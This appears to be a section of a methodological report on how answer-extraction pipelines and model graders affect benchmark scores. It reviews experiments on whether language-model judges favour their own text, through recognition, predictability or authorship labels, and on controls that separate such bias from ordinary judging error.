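Outside the index, Artificial Analysis uses patterns to extract answers for Global-MMLU-Lite, a multiple-choice test it runs in 16 languages. Lettered answers avoid the thousands separators that distorted the French arithmetic scores. A pattern can still miss a letter if it requires a particular phrase around the letter, since that phrase changes with the language.

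The entries for AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf name the grader and describe its task but don't report how often the grader agrees with people.

### One pipeline from web page to score

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) describe their parser much more fully in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They tested whether a model scores the same through a chatbot's website as through its API, the programming interface that most benchmarks use. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same questions from nine benchmarks by both routes to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, and ran every question five times. Scores averaged 3.4 points higher through the API.

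For a multiple-choice question on the website, the pipeline works like this:

1. The software saves the finished web page, keeps the last response and removes buttons, citation controls and duplicated text.
2. Five patterns search the response in a fixed order, for forms such as "answer: B", "the answer is B" or a line that starts with "B.". If all five fail, a looser pattern takes the last letter that follows "answer" or "correct".
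3. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads the response without the reference answer. It returns a letter, or "NONE" if the response asks for clarification, refuses, or ranks several options.
4. The pipeline keeps GPT-4o-mini's letter if there is one, and compares it with the reference answer.

GPT-4o-mini protects the scores from a flaw in the patterns. As printed, the first pattern accepts any letter, in upper or lower case, that comes after "answer" and a space, so it would read "The answer is B" as I, the first letter of "is". That misreading could pass as an answer on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, because the pipeline accepts letters from A to I there, but I is not a valid option on the other benchmarks.

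The flaw can affect a score only when GPT-4o-mini doesn't supply a letter. Wang and colleagues say in one passage that they drop the response from the calculation if the model returns "NONE", and in another that they use the pattern's letter instead. Under the second rule, a response that says "I can't tell which answer is right" could be recorded as choosing I. Wang and colleagues don't report how many letters came from the patterns.

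The other benchmarks use different combinations of patterns and models:

- **GSM8K:** GPT-4o-mini extracts the final number, and the pipeline removes commas before comparing it with the reference answer.
- **BBQ, a test of social bias:** six patterns run first and GPT-4o-mini reads only what they miss, according to one passage. The general description puts the model first for every benchmark.
- **AITA, a test of flattery in moral disputes:** patterns look for a verdict in the first 150 characters, and no model is involved.
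- **AA-Omniscience:** GPT-4o-mini sees the reference answer and grades the response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

Scores on AA-Omniscience depend on the grading rules as well as the grader. Wang and colleagues count partial answers as correct and say that they leave out questions the model did not attempt. A model with 40 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 20 refusals would score 50% with the refusals left out, compared with 40% if they counted as failures.

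The pipeline assigned a score to 101,977 of 102,048 responses and excluded the other 71. The exclusions were too few to affect the overall result, but about 50 came from BBQ, and about 20 of those were responses from GPT 5.3 on the ChatGPT website. GPT 5.3 appeared to score 2.5 points higher on BBQ through the website than through the API. Counting its unreadable responses as wrong would cut that lead to a little over one point.

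### What the audit of 1,280 responses covers

One of the researchers checked the pipeline by hand. For each combination of model, benchmark and route, she took the run with the lowest score and read the responses that the pipeline had marked wrong or could not parse. For AA-Omniscience, she read a random sample of 100. She disagreed with the pipeline on 17 of 1,280 responses (98.7% agreement). Ten of the 17 disagreements were on TruthfulQA.

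This is good evidence that the pipeline rarely missed a correct answer. Across the study, about one in seven responses was marked wrong, so even if all 17 misread responses were correct, errors at that rate would lower the average score by only about 0.2 points.

The audit provides very little evidence about false credit. If GPT-4o-mini extracted the right letter from a wrong answer, the pipeline marked the response correct and the reviewer never saw it. The AA-Omniscience sample may have included some credited answers, but its 100 responses were spread across seven systems and two routes, or about seven per combination. The 98.7% is therefore not an estimate of accuracy over all responses, and it isn't comparable with agreement figures from studies that sampled both right and wrong answers.

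The main finding is fairly safe despite this gap. The same pipeline reads answers from both the API and the website, so a parser that favoured ChatGPT's answers would raise both of ChatGPT's scores and leave the difference between them almost unchanged. The parser could create a false difference only by making different errors on the two routes. The largest average difference, 11.9 points, was on AITA, where GPT-4o-mini did not parse any answers. Comparisons between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would be less reliable, but Wang and colleagues avoid comparing the three companies directly for other reasons, such as different subscription plans.

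### When the grader and the tested model share a developer

OpenAI made both GPT-4o-mini and two of the seven systems in the chatbot study. Such overlaps are common, and several studies from earlier sections have them. A different group, Wang and colleagues, also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in their study of whether models act on their stated confidence.

| Evaluation | Model that reads or grades | Its task | Related tested models |
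|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, chatbot websites | GPT-4o-mini | Extracts answers; grades AA-Omniscience | GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, stated confidence | GPT-4o-mini | Grades answers | GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-4.1 mini |
| Artificial Analysis, four evaluations | GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Luna | Grades answers or applies a rubric | OpenAI's models |
| Artificial Analysis, AA-Briefcase | Claude, GPT and Gemini models | Applies a rubric; compares pairs | GPT-5.5 itself; models from the same three developers |
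| Humanity's Last Exam, 2025 scripts | o3-mini | Extracts and matches | OpenAI's models |
| Inspect, if no grader is named | The model under test | Grades answers | Every tested model |
| *ABCD* | A small Qwen 3 model | Finds the option closest to the answer | Qwen 3 models |
| *Let Me Speak Freely?* | Claude 3 Haiku | Extracts answers | Claude 3 Haiku itself |
| *EuroLLM-22B* | A panel with Qwen 3 and a Llama-based model | Matches answers | Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B |

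The table shows which evaluations could be affected by self-preference or family preference. It doesn't show that any of these models favoured answers from itself or other models in its family, and there is much less opportunity for such bias in the rows where the model only extracts answers.

A shared developer is also a rough measure of how closely two models are related. GPT-4o-mini is much older than GPT 5.4, and the two may write quite differently. The table doesn't account for models trained on another company's output.

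The chatbot study breaks down its 17 disagreements by benchmark, not by tested model. Even a breakdown by model would provide little evidence. If errors were spread evenly, about five of the 17 would involve the two OpenAI systems, and counts that small could easily differ by chance.

*ABCD* tried other models for matching answers to options and found that the choice made little difference to its results. This makes a large family effect less likely there, although the paper didn't test for one directly.

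Papers can also omit the grader's exact version. The chatbot study lists a dated version of GPT 5.4 among its tested models but identifies its parser only as "gpt-4o-mini". If OpenAI pointed that name at a different version, someone repeating the study could get different readings from the same responses.

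## Experiments on whether and why models favour their own text

Using a grader from the same developer as a tested model is a problem only if models favour text like their own. Researchers have looked for this mainly in judges that compare or score responses, not in parsers. They have proposed two main causes. A judge might rate its own text higher because it recognises it, or it might favour any text it would have been likely to write, whoever wrote it.

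### Early measurements

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave six models 80 two-turn questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Language models then judged pairs of responses, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher win rate, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

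Comparing the judges' verdicts with human votes helps account for the possibility that some models' responses really were better. But the judges also gave some other models higher win rates than people did, so the extra wins they gave their own responses may only reflect general differences between human and model judgement. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the models showed self-preference. They also thought a controlled test would be difficult, because it is hard to rewrite a response in another model's style without changing its quality.

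Claude-v1's figure is especially uncertain. When Claude-v1 compared two similar GPT-3.5 answers, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 24% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4. Contradictory verdicts count as ties, and the win rates exclude ties, so Claude-v1's win rates are probably based on fewer comparisons.

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, had 16 models answer 50 questions and judge one another's responses in pairs. The prompts labelled the two writers "System Star" and "System Square", and each judge saw every pair in both orders. A second version used the models' real names. The table shows how often some of the judges preferred their own response.

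| Judge | Neutral names | Real names |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 6% |
| ChatGPT | 58% | 17% |
| Koala 7B | 48% | 86% |
| InstructGPT | 28% | 27% |
| Vicuna 13B | 27% | 45% |

Random choice gives about a quarter, evidently because a preference counts only if the judge picks the same response in both orders. This rule also explains much of GPT-4's fall from 78% to 6%. With real names, GPT-4 picked whichever response came first in 46% of comparisons and whichever came second in 33%, so it chose consistently in only about a fifth. The fall is therefore poor evidence that naming the writers removes self-preference.

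The 78% figure has a different problem, because it counts every deserved win over a weaker model as bias. Koo and colleagues acknowledge this. They checked quality with an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer, and concluded that quality probably did not explain the preferences because all the models scored between about 0.81 and 0.86. It seems more likely that the measure was too coarse, since it scored GPT-4 almost the same as much smaller models. *Beyond the Surface* makes the same general objection to comparing a judge's scores for its own and other models' responses without an independent measure of quality.

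### News summaries by three models

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They took 2,000 news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets, which also contain summaries written by people. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model each summarised the articles, in one sentence for XSUM and in three or four short lines for CNN/DailyMail. The researchers standardised punctuation and capital letters so that these wouldn't reveal the writer.

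Each model then saw an article with two summaries, one of them its own. One prompt asked which summary it had written, and another asked which it preferred. The researchers used the probabilities the model assigned to the answers "1" and "2", averaged over both orders:

$$s=\frac{1}{2}\left[P(1\mid\text{own summary first})+P(2\mid\text{own summary second})\right]$$

The first prompt gives a recognition score, and the second gives a self-preference score. A score of 0.5 on either means that the model does not distinguish its own summary from the other one.

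GPT-4 scored 0.67 for recognition and 0.71 for self-preference on XSUM, and 0.75 and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-3.5 slightly favoured its own summaries on XSUM (0.58) but favoured the alternatives on CNN/DailyMail (0.43). Llama 2's scores were all close to 0.5, but they are not very informative because its preference changed with the order of the summaries 89% of the time.

Panickssery and colleagues also collected 900 human judgements to see whether GPT-4's summaries were simply better. People preferred them to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. The researchers argue that GPT-4 favours its own summaries more than this difference justifies, but an unbiased judge could also choose them more often than people do. If six people in ten prefer GPT-4's summary in every pair, a judge that always agrees with the majority picks it every time. The comparison would be more convincing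 if it showed how often GPT-4 chose its own summary when a clear majority of people preferred the other one.

GPT-4's scores also include comparisons with the human-written summaries, where all three judges favoured their own text most strongly. Part of the effect could therefore be a general preference for model-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines data on that general preference, broken down by pair of writing and choosing models, and finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own text.

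A better argument compares two judges. Suppose model A's self-preference score against B is 0.7, and B's against A is also 0.7. If both applied the same standard of quality, the scores would add up to 1, because whatever A gained B would lose. Panickssery and colleagues found sums above 1, so for at least some articles both judges favoured their own summaries. One model writing better summaries can't explain this. But it could happen without either model recognising its own text, for example if each had learned a slightly different idea of a good summary and wrote accordingly.

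### Training a model to recognise its summaries

To find out whether recognition causes self-preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries labelled with the correct author. They trained the models on up to 500 articles from one of the two datasets and tested them on both. As controls, they trained other versions to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. They trained two more to give arbitrary answers, one always answering "1" and the other answering at random. The table gives the scores for some versions of GPT-3.5.

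| Training | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: self-preference | CNN/DailyMail: recognition | CNN/DailyMail: self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognition, 500 XSUM articles | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Recognition, 500 CNN/DailyMail articles | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Readability, XSUM articles | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Length, CNN/DailyMail articles | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

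Self-preference rose and fell with self-recognition across all 16 fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, and the two scores never differed by more than 0.1 on either test set. Fine-tuning alone doesn't raise self-preference, because some of the control tasks lowered both scores. The results support a causal reading because the researchers deliberately changed recognition and self-preference changed too, even on a dataset not used in training.

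The match may come from the similarity of the prompts, though. The recognition and preference prompts have the same layout, share most of their wording and allow only "1" or "2" as an answer. The version trained to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary chose its own summary 17% of the time when asked which it had written and 19% when asked which it preferred (treating the scores as percentages). It was probably picking the longer summary whichever question it was asked. A version trained to pick its own summary could likewise have kept picking it when asked for a preference, even if recognition hadn't changed its view of quality.

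Ratings of single summaries partly check whether the model is copying its answer from one paired question to another, because they use a different question and a scale from one to five. The researchers divided a judge's rating of its own summary by the sum of that rating and its rating of the alternative, so 0.5 again means no difference. After recognition training on XSUM, GPT-3.5's score rose from 0.50 to 0.58 against Llama 2's summaries and from 0.50 to 0.60 against Claude 2's, although Claude 2's summaries were not in the training data. Copying doesn't easily explain these increases. Training on the other dataset had a much smaller effect (0.53 and 0.52), and training on readability also raised the score against Llama 2 to 0.52.

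The evidence from Llama 2 is weaker. The paper states that fine-tuning raised both models' recognition accuracy above 90%, but after training on 500 articles, Llama 2 scored only 0.45 on XSUM and 0.59 on CNN/DailyMail, even when the training and test articles came from the same dataset.

Causation could also run the other way, since a model might prefer a summary for some other reason and then name it as its own because it seems good. Panickssery and colleagues tested a related possibility, that fine-tuned models wrote better summaries, and found that judges slightly favoured the original models' summaries. This doesn't rule out that models attribute text to themselves because they think it is good. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) later found that stronger models tended to recognise their own text more accurately, partly because they attributed to themselves the text they considered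 better.

This also complicates correlations between individual answers. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written an XSUM summary and its preference for that summary had a Kendall correlation of 0.41. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 70% of pairs of its summaries, the model more strongly preferred the one it was more confident it had written. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and self-preference when the judge's own answer was wrong. In both studies, recognition could have caused the preference, or a mistaken belief that the answer was good could have caused both the recognition and the preference.

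### When the author names are swapped

Panickssery and colleagues also added the author's name after each summary, either correctly or with the two names swapped. The table gives the self-preference scores, which follow the actual author and not the name shown.

| Dataset and names shown | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-3.5 as judge | Llama 2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, correct names | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
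| XSUM, swapped names | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| CNN/DailyMail, correct names | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| CNN/DailyMail, swapped names | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled with their own name. The text had not changed, so the names must have caused the reversal. On CNN/DailyMail, however, GPT-4 still strongly favoured its own summary even when the prompt attributed it to someone else.

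The reversal does not establish that judges recognise unlabelled text. Correct names raised GPT-4's score by only about 0.03 on each dataset compared with no names. So small a rise would be expected if GPT-4 could already identify its own summary, but also if it already favoured that summary for another reason. A judge could also favour a summary labelled "GPT-4" because its training data describes GPT-4 as a strong model, and many other judges might do the same.

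Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence that self-recognition causes self-preference, and say that proving it would require tools for examining a model's internal workings. They limit their claim to a model's general ability to recognise its own text. Models that are better at this show more self-preference, but a judge may have favoured some summaries without recognising them as its own.

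### Predictable text

The second explanation does not require recognition. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it, and perplexity summarises how predictable a whole response is to that model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i)\right)$$

Here $p(w_i)$ is the probability of token *i*, and *n* is the number of tokens. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of one half, and 10 if every token has a probability of one tenth. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model tends to write tokens that it assigns a high probability. A judge that favoured predictable text would therefore favour its own text even if it could not tell who wrote it.

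Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a revised version of a 2024 paper, tested this with conversations from Chatbot Arena. They first measured self-preference in eight models by comparing how often the judge agreed with people in two situations:

$$\text{Bias}=P(\text{judge picks own}\mid\text{people prefer own})-P(\text{judge picks other}\mid\text{people prefer other})$$

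GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.52. It agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 votes for its own responses (94%) but with 118 of the 278 votes for another model's response (42%). Vicuna 13B and Koala 13B also favoured their own responses, while the other five models scored close to zero or slightly negative.

This measure can overstate the bias of a strong model. People preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of these comparisons, and some of the votes against it may reflect unusual preferences. If 88% of people preferred GPT-4's response in every pair, a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with every vote for GPT-4 and none of the votes against it. Its bias score would be 1, the maximum, even if it had no self-preference.

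For six of the eight models, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of responses by the difference in their perplexity and recorded how often each judge and the human voters chose the first response. Five of the six judges chose lower-perplexity responses more often, and four of them showed this preference more strongly than people did. The human comparison matters because predictable text may also be clearer or more accurate.

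Wataoka and colleagues then separated pairs that contained the judge's own response from pairs that did not. For four of the six judges, the win rates at a given perplexity difference were similar in both groups. They conclude that a judge's preference depends on how predictable a response is rather than on who wrote it.

The result is less general than this suggests because it depends mostly on two models, Vicuna 13B and Koala 13B. GPT-4, which had by far the highest bias score, was not part of the perplexity analysis because its perplexity values were not available. Two of the four judges with similar win rates had shown little self-preference, so there was hardly any bias to explain in them. Wataoka and colleagues later added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favoured predictable text more than people did. But the dataset had no responses from those models, so the experiment could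 not test whether they favoured their own text beyond its predictability.

### Telling recognition and predictability apart

If predictability alone explains self-preference, a judge should favour another model's response as much as its own when both have the same perplexity. Changing a label should make little difference, because the response stays equally predictable. If recognition matters, a judge should still favour its own text at equal perplexity, and should favour it less when something prevents recognition.

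Pombal and colleagues tried the first comparison with nine open models. They divided a judge's error rate on its own failures by its error rate on other models' failures, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but only 1.03 on HealthBench, which tests medical conversations. Predictability therefore can't easily account for the whole effect in programming. The comparison isn't exact, because outputs in the same quarter can still differ in perplexity.

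Each judge was also asked whether it had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that judges correctly identified as their own, and lower for those they failed to identify. This fits the recognition explanation, but a judge that mistakes faulty code for working code may both pass it and attribute it to itself.

Other evidence suggests that models often recognise their own text too poorly for recognition to explain much of their preference for it. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models had to say whether they had written a given text. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, and most models did worse than that. When they had to name which of the ten wrote a text, they did little better than chance.

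A model that nearly always answers "no" may still be sensitive to authorship. When Panickssery and colleagues showed GPT-4 one summary at a time, its average confidence that it had written the summary stayed below 0.2 for every source, including itself. But it could distinguish its own summaries fairly well when it saw two side by side. Testing only yes/no answers would miss this ability, which a judge comparing two responses might use.

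The explanations may also overlap, since a model could recognise its own text partly because the text is predictable. A better experiment would change how well a judge recognises its text without changing the text's perplexity for that judge. The fine-tuning study may have come close, because it trained models to identify authors and then showed them existing summaries. However, it did not measure whether the training changed perplexity.

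### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (August 2026) tested labels without using model names or text written by the models. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story ideas, each typically describing an event, character, setting or style. Each model picked the 20 most useful ideas, and this was repeated 30 times. The models later scored these selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, tellability (whether the story has a point worth telling) and how much the ideas depend on one another.

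Every model chose from the same list of sentences, which people had prepared in advance, so nobody could identify a model from its wording. The models still made different choices, and a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher on average, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. After the researchers controlled for selection quality and each judge's strictness, and removed two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Other studies have also found that much of the measured self-preference disappears under stricter controls.

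In the label experiment, Chae and colleagues paired a selection by each judge with one by another model that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The judge then scored both selections under two descriptions, one calling the selection "your own selection" and the other attributing it to "another language model". There were 40 pairs per judge and 4,800 evaluations in total.

The "own" label produced scores 0.43 points higher than the "other" label. The actual author made almost no difference (0.02 points), and the label had the same effect on selections by the judge and by other models. The table shows how far each label moved the average score from the unlabelled baseline for seven of the judges.

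| Judge | "Own" label | "Other" label |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label, but the size and direction of each label's effect varied between judges. On average, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points and the "other" label lowered them by about 0.28, so the "other" label accounted for most of the gap. Some of that reduction may come from the phrase "language model", which appears only in the "other" label. Testing a third label, such as "a selection by a language model", would help to separate the effect of the phrase from the effect of attributing the selection to another model.

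The effect was smaller in a second experiment, in which the judges scored 90 research proposals from 1 to 10 after another model had rewritten them in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The overall increase is about 2% of the scale's range, compared with 7% in the story experiment. The lower feasibility scores also mean that general leniency cannot fully explain the label's effect.

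Predictability of the content can't explain these shifts, because the content stayed the same. Chae and colleagues also argue that the unlabelled result counts against predictability, since each judge's own choices should have been the most familiar to it. That argument is weaker, because they didn't measure perplexity, and a list of ideas that a judge tends to choose isn't necessarily more predictable to it as text when someone else wrote the list. The label result fits the recognition explanation, but only shows what judges do when told who the author is.

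A prompt that tells the judge which responses are its own can create favouritism where there was none. This could affect systems in which a model reviews its own draft and compares it with another model's. Leaving out authorship labels avoids this problem, but the writing style may still give the judge clues, so researchers have also tried rewording responses to hide authorship.

### From judging to parsing

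A parser reads the same wording as a judge, so recognising its own text or finding the text predictable could affect it too. But a parser only has to report the answer, which requires much less judgement than choosing between two summaries or rating the originality of a story idea.

A parser could favour its own text when a response is unclear. If its own response to the pens question wavers between 39 and 41, it might settle on an answer, but return "no valid answer" when another model's response wavers in the same way. A model that also compares the answer with the reference has more room for favouritism, because it can accept an incomplete or loosely worded answer as close enough.

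Predictable wording could also help a parser read its own responses accurately. A model that usually puts its answer in a particular phrase may find it there more reliably than in an unfamiliar one. This would raise the hit rate for its own responses without crediting wrong answers. The ranking could still change, as in the earlier example where the weaker model overtook the stronger one because its answers were easier to read.

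Labels probably matter less for parsers, because many extraction prompts contain only the response and perhaps the question. But Jo and colleagues recommend having the tested model extract the answer from its own earlier response, and in that case the layout of the conversation may reveal that the response is its own.

None of the experiments in this section measured extraction errors. The closest evidence is Jo and colleagues' comparison of regenerators, which showed no sign of general self-preference.

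## Separating self-preference from ordinary judging error

A judge that picks its own response may be showing self-preference, but that response may also be better, or the judge may be unable to tell which is better because it can't answer the question itself. Researchers have controlled first for response quality and then for the judge's inability to answer. Each control reduced the measured self-preference but did not eliminate it.

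### When the judge's own response is better

Chen and colleagues dealt with the first confound by using tasks with checkable answers. They tested 11 judges from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Every judge compared its own responses with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o. The questions came from MATH500 (500 competition problems), MMLU and MBPP+ (short Python programming tasks), so the researchers could use answer keys and test programs to determine which responses were correct.

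Models with higher benchmark scores picked their own responses more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. But they also judged more accurately on questions where exactly one of the two responses was correct, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

For the same questions, Chen and colleagues calculated what share of a judge's votes for itself was deserved. On MATH500, the share was 97% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 95% for Llama 3.3 70B. They conclude that strong models favour themselves mostly because their responses are better.

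The 97% is less reassuring than it sounds. If a strong model is right on 95 of 100 questions where only one response is correct, it can vote for itself every time without reading either response and 95% of its votes will be deserved. A model's votes on the questions it got wrong are more informative. When Qwen 2.5 72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it picked its own response 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models tended to show more of this harmful self-preference, especially on these two benchmarks.

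Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* uses neutral judges, which are models unrelated to the judge under test and its opponents. Its measure, the DBG score, subtracts their verdict from the judge's:

$$\text{DBG}=\text{share of items where the judge picks its own response}-\text{share where the neutral judges pick it}$$

If a judge picks its own response on 60 of 100 items and the neutral judges pick it on 45, the score is 15 points. Roytburg and colleagues, who reused the released data, describe a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 that decided by majority vote. The tasks were everyday requests from AlpacaEval, questions that test truthfulness, and German–English translation.

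The subtraction prevents a strong model from looking biased just because it usually wins. But the 15 points may still come from a difference in taste between the judge and the panel, or from poor judging unrelated to authorship.

### Questions the judge can't answer

The second confound remains even with a perfect answer key. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of wrong answers to questions it failed itself and 20% of wrong answers to questions it got right, regardless of which model wrote them. All of its own wrong answers are, by definition, to questions it failed. If only half of the other models' wrong answers are to those questions, the judge accepts 60% of its own wrong answers and 40% of theirs. This 20-point gap looks like self-preference, but it arises only because the models failed different questions.

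A parser is less exposed to this problem, as long as it doesn't solve the question itself.

To isolate the problem, Roytburg and colleagues first split a judge's bias into two parts. Let *a* be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own response is better, and *p* the average probability with which it votes for itself. Let *h* be that probability when its response is better and *f* the probability when its response is worse. These are the judge's hit rate and false credit rate on its own work, and the earlier formula for an observed score gives

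$$p-a=(1-a)\,f-a\,(1-h)$$

The first term is the credit the judge wrongly gives its own worse responses, and the second is the credit it wrongly withholds from its own better ones. The two can cancel out. If the judge's response is better in 80% of comparisons, *h* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.4, then each term is 8 percentage points and the overall bias is zero. A measure based only on the difference between *p* and *a*, such as the DBG score, would show no bias in this case.

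Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on *f*. But a high *f* isn't evidence of self-preference either, since a judge that guesses will pick any inferior response about half the time.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Their test asks whether the judge would have been just as generous to someone else. For the question about Maya's pens, where 39 is correct, it works like this:

1. The judge had answered 41 and its opponent 39. The judge compares the two responses in both orders, and the researchers average the probability of a vote for the judge's own response.
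2. They find a substitute, another model that also gave a wrong answer, such as 48.
3. The judge compares the substitute's response with the same opponent's response.
4. The researchers subtract the second probability from the first. If several substitutes are available, they use the average.

A positive average difference counted as self-preference, and a paired t-test checked whether it could be due to chance. When there was no answer key, a response counted as wrong if the neutral judges preferred the opponent's.

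Roytburg and colleagues applied this to four earlier studies, covering nine datasets and 16 models. On MATH500, the results for two judges differed widely.

| Judge | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for substitutes' wrong answers | Difference | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 points | 144 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |

Llama 3.2 3B voted for its own wrong answers 30.6% of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong answers slightly more often, so its errors reflect poor judging rather than self-preference.

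The result for Qwen 2.5 72B still holds, but it rests on only 20 items, and the reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 30 points. The difference also depended on the opponent, from 4.9 points against Mistral 7B to 38.8 against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Against Mistral, Qwen gave its own wrong answers 99.6% of its vote and the substitutes' wrong answers 94.7%, although Mistral was right each time. The substitutes' share was already so high that self-preference could add little to it.

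The control changes which judges look biased, so someone choosing a judge by its uncorrected rate could avoid the wrong model. On AlpacaEval, the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 had the highest uncorrected rate of eight judges (49.8%), but its difference was −0.2 points. The 32-billion-parameter version had the lowest uncorrected rate (22.3%) and the second-largest difference (11.9 points).

### Two versions of the headline

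The abstract and introduction give nearly opposite accounts of the overall result. Read literally, the abstract attributes 89.6% of self-preference to the results that remain significant, while the introduction attributes it to the judges' uncertainty. The main results table, which covers 54 combinations of judge and dataset, supports the introduction.

| Figure in the text | What the results table gives |
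|---|---|
| Average reduction of 89.6% | 89.6% over 50 rows, leaving out four on news summaries; 93.5% over all 54 |
| 51% stay significant (abstract); 50% lose significance (introduction) | 28 of 54 are significant (52%), and 26 are not |
| 44% show no bias or a negative one | 21 of 54 (39%) |
| 37,448 evaluation pairs | Item counts that add up to 23,399 |

The paper doesn't explain how it counted the 37,448 pairs, which may include comparisons that the table leaves out. The other mismatches are small and don't affect the conclusion.

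The 89.6% reduction needs careful interpretation because it compares a share of votes, which can't be negative, with a difference between two shares, which can be. A judge that tossed a coin would go from 50% to zero, which would count as a 100% reduction in self-preference even though the judge had none to begin with. If a judge favours other models' mistakes, the reduction exceeds 100%, as with Llama 3.2 3B, which reached 167% on MMLU.

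Averaged over the same 50 rows, judges gave 38.8% of their vote to their own wrong answers and 34.0% to the substitutes' wrong answers, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. Among the 28 significant results, the difference averages about 10 points, which is large enough to matter when two models are close.

Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of a difference here. Qwen 2.5 7B's 9.4-point difference on MATH500, with 29 items, narrowly missed significance, while Llama 3.1 8B's 1.0-point difference on MBPP+, with 107 items, was significant. Even if no judge favoured itself, two or three of 54 tests could be significant at the 5% level by chance.

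Roytburg and colleagues also argue that uncertainty is the cause because each judge's votes had similar entropy for its own responses and for the substitutes'. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when the vote is split evenly. This argument adds little, because entropy doesn't show which response the judge favored. If a judge gives its own response 60% of the vote, and gives a substitute 40% when it takes that response's place, the entropy is the same in both cases, even though the judge favored its own response and not the substitute.

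### Are the substitutes a fair comparison?

The test requires only that the judge and the substitute both did worse than the opponent, but one wrong response can still be much better than another. For example, in the pens question, a response that makes one slip at the end is more convincing than one that multiplies the wrong numbers.

The news summaries show how this can go wrong. GPT-4's substitutes were DeepSeek-V3 and two models with 405 billion parameters, all much newer than GPT-4. On CNN/DailyMail, when GPT-5's reference verdict favored the opponent's summary, GPT-4 gave its own summaries 49.2% of its vote and the substitutes' summaries 67.0%. The gap probably arose because the newer models' losing summaries were better than GPT-4's. Without accounting for that difference in quality, the result would suggest that GPT-4 is biased against itself, contrary to what Panickssery and colleagues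 had reported.

For the strongest judges, the mismatch is probably in the opposite direction. On MMLU, the difference grew steadily with the size of the Qwen 2.5 model, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that stronger models favor their own wrong answers more. But few models are as capable as the largest Qwen, so its substitutes are mostly weaker, and their wrong answers may be easier to spot.

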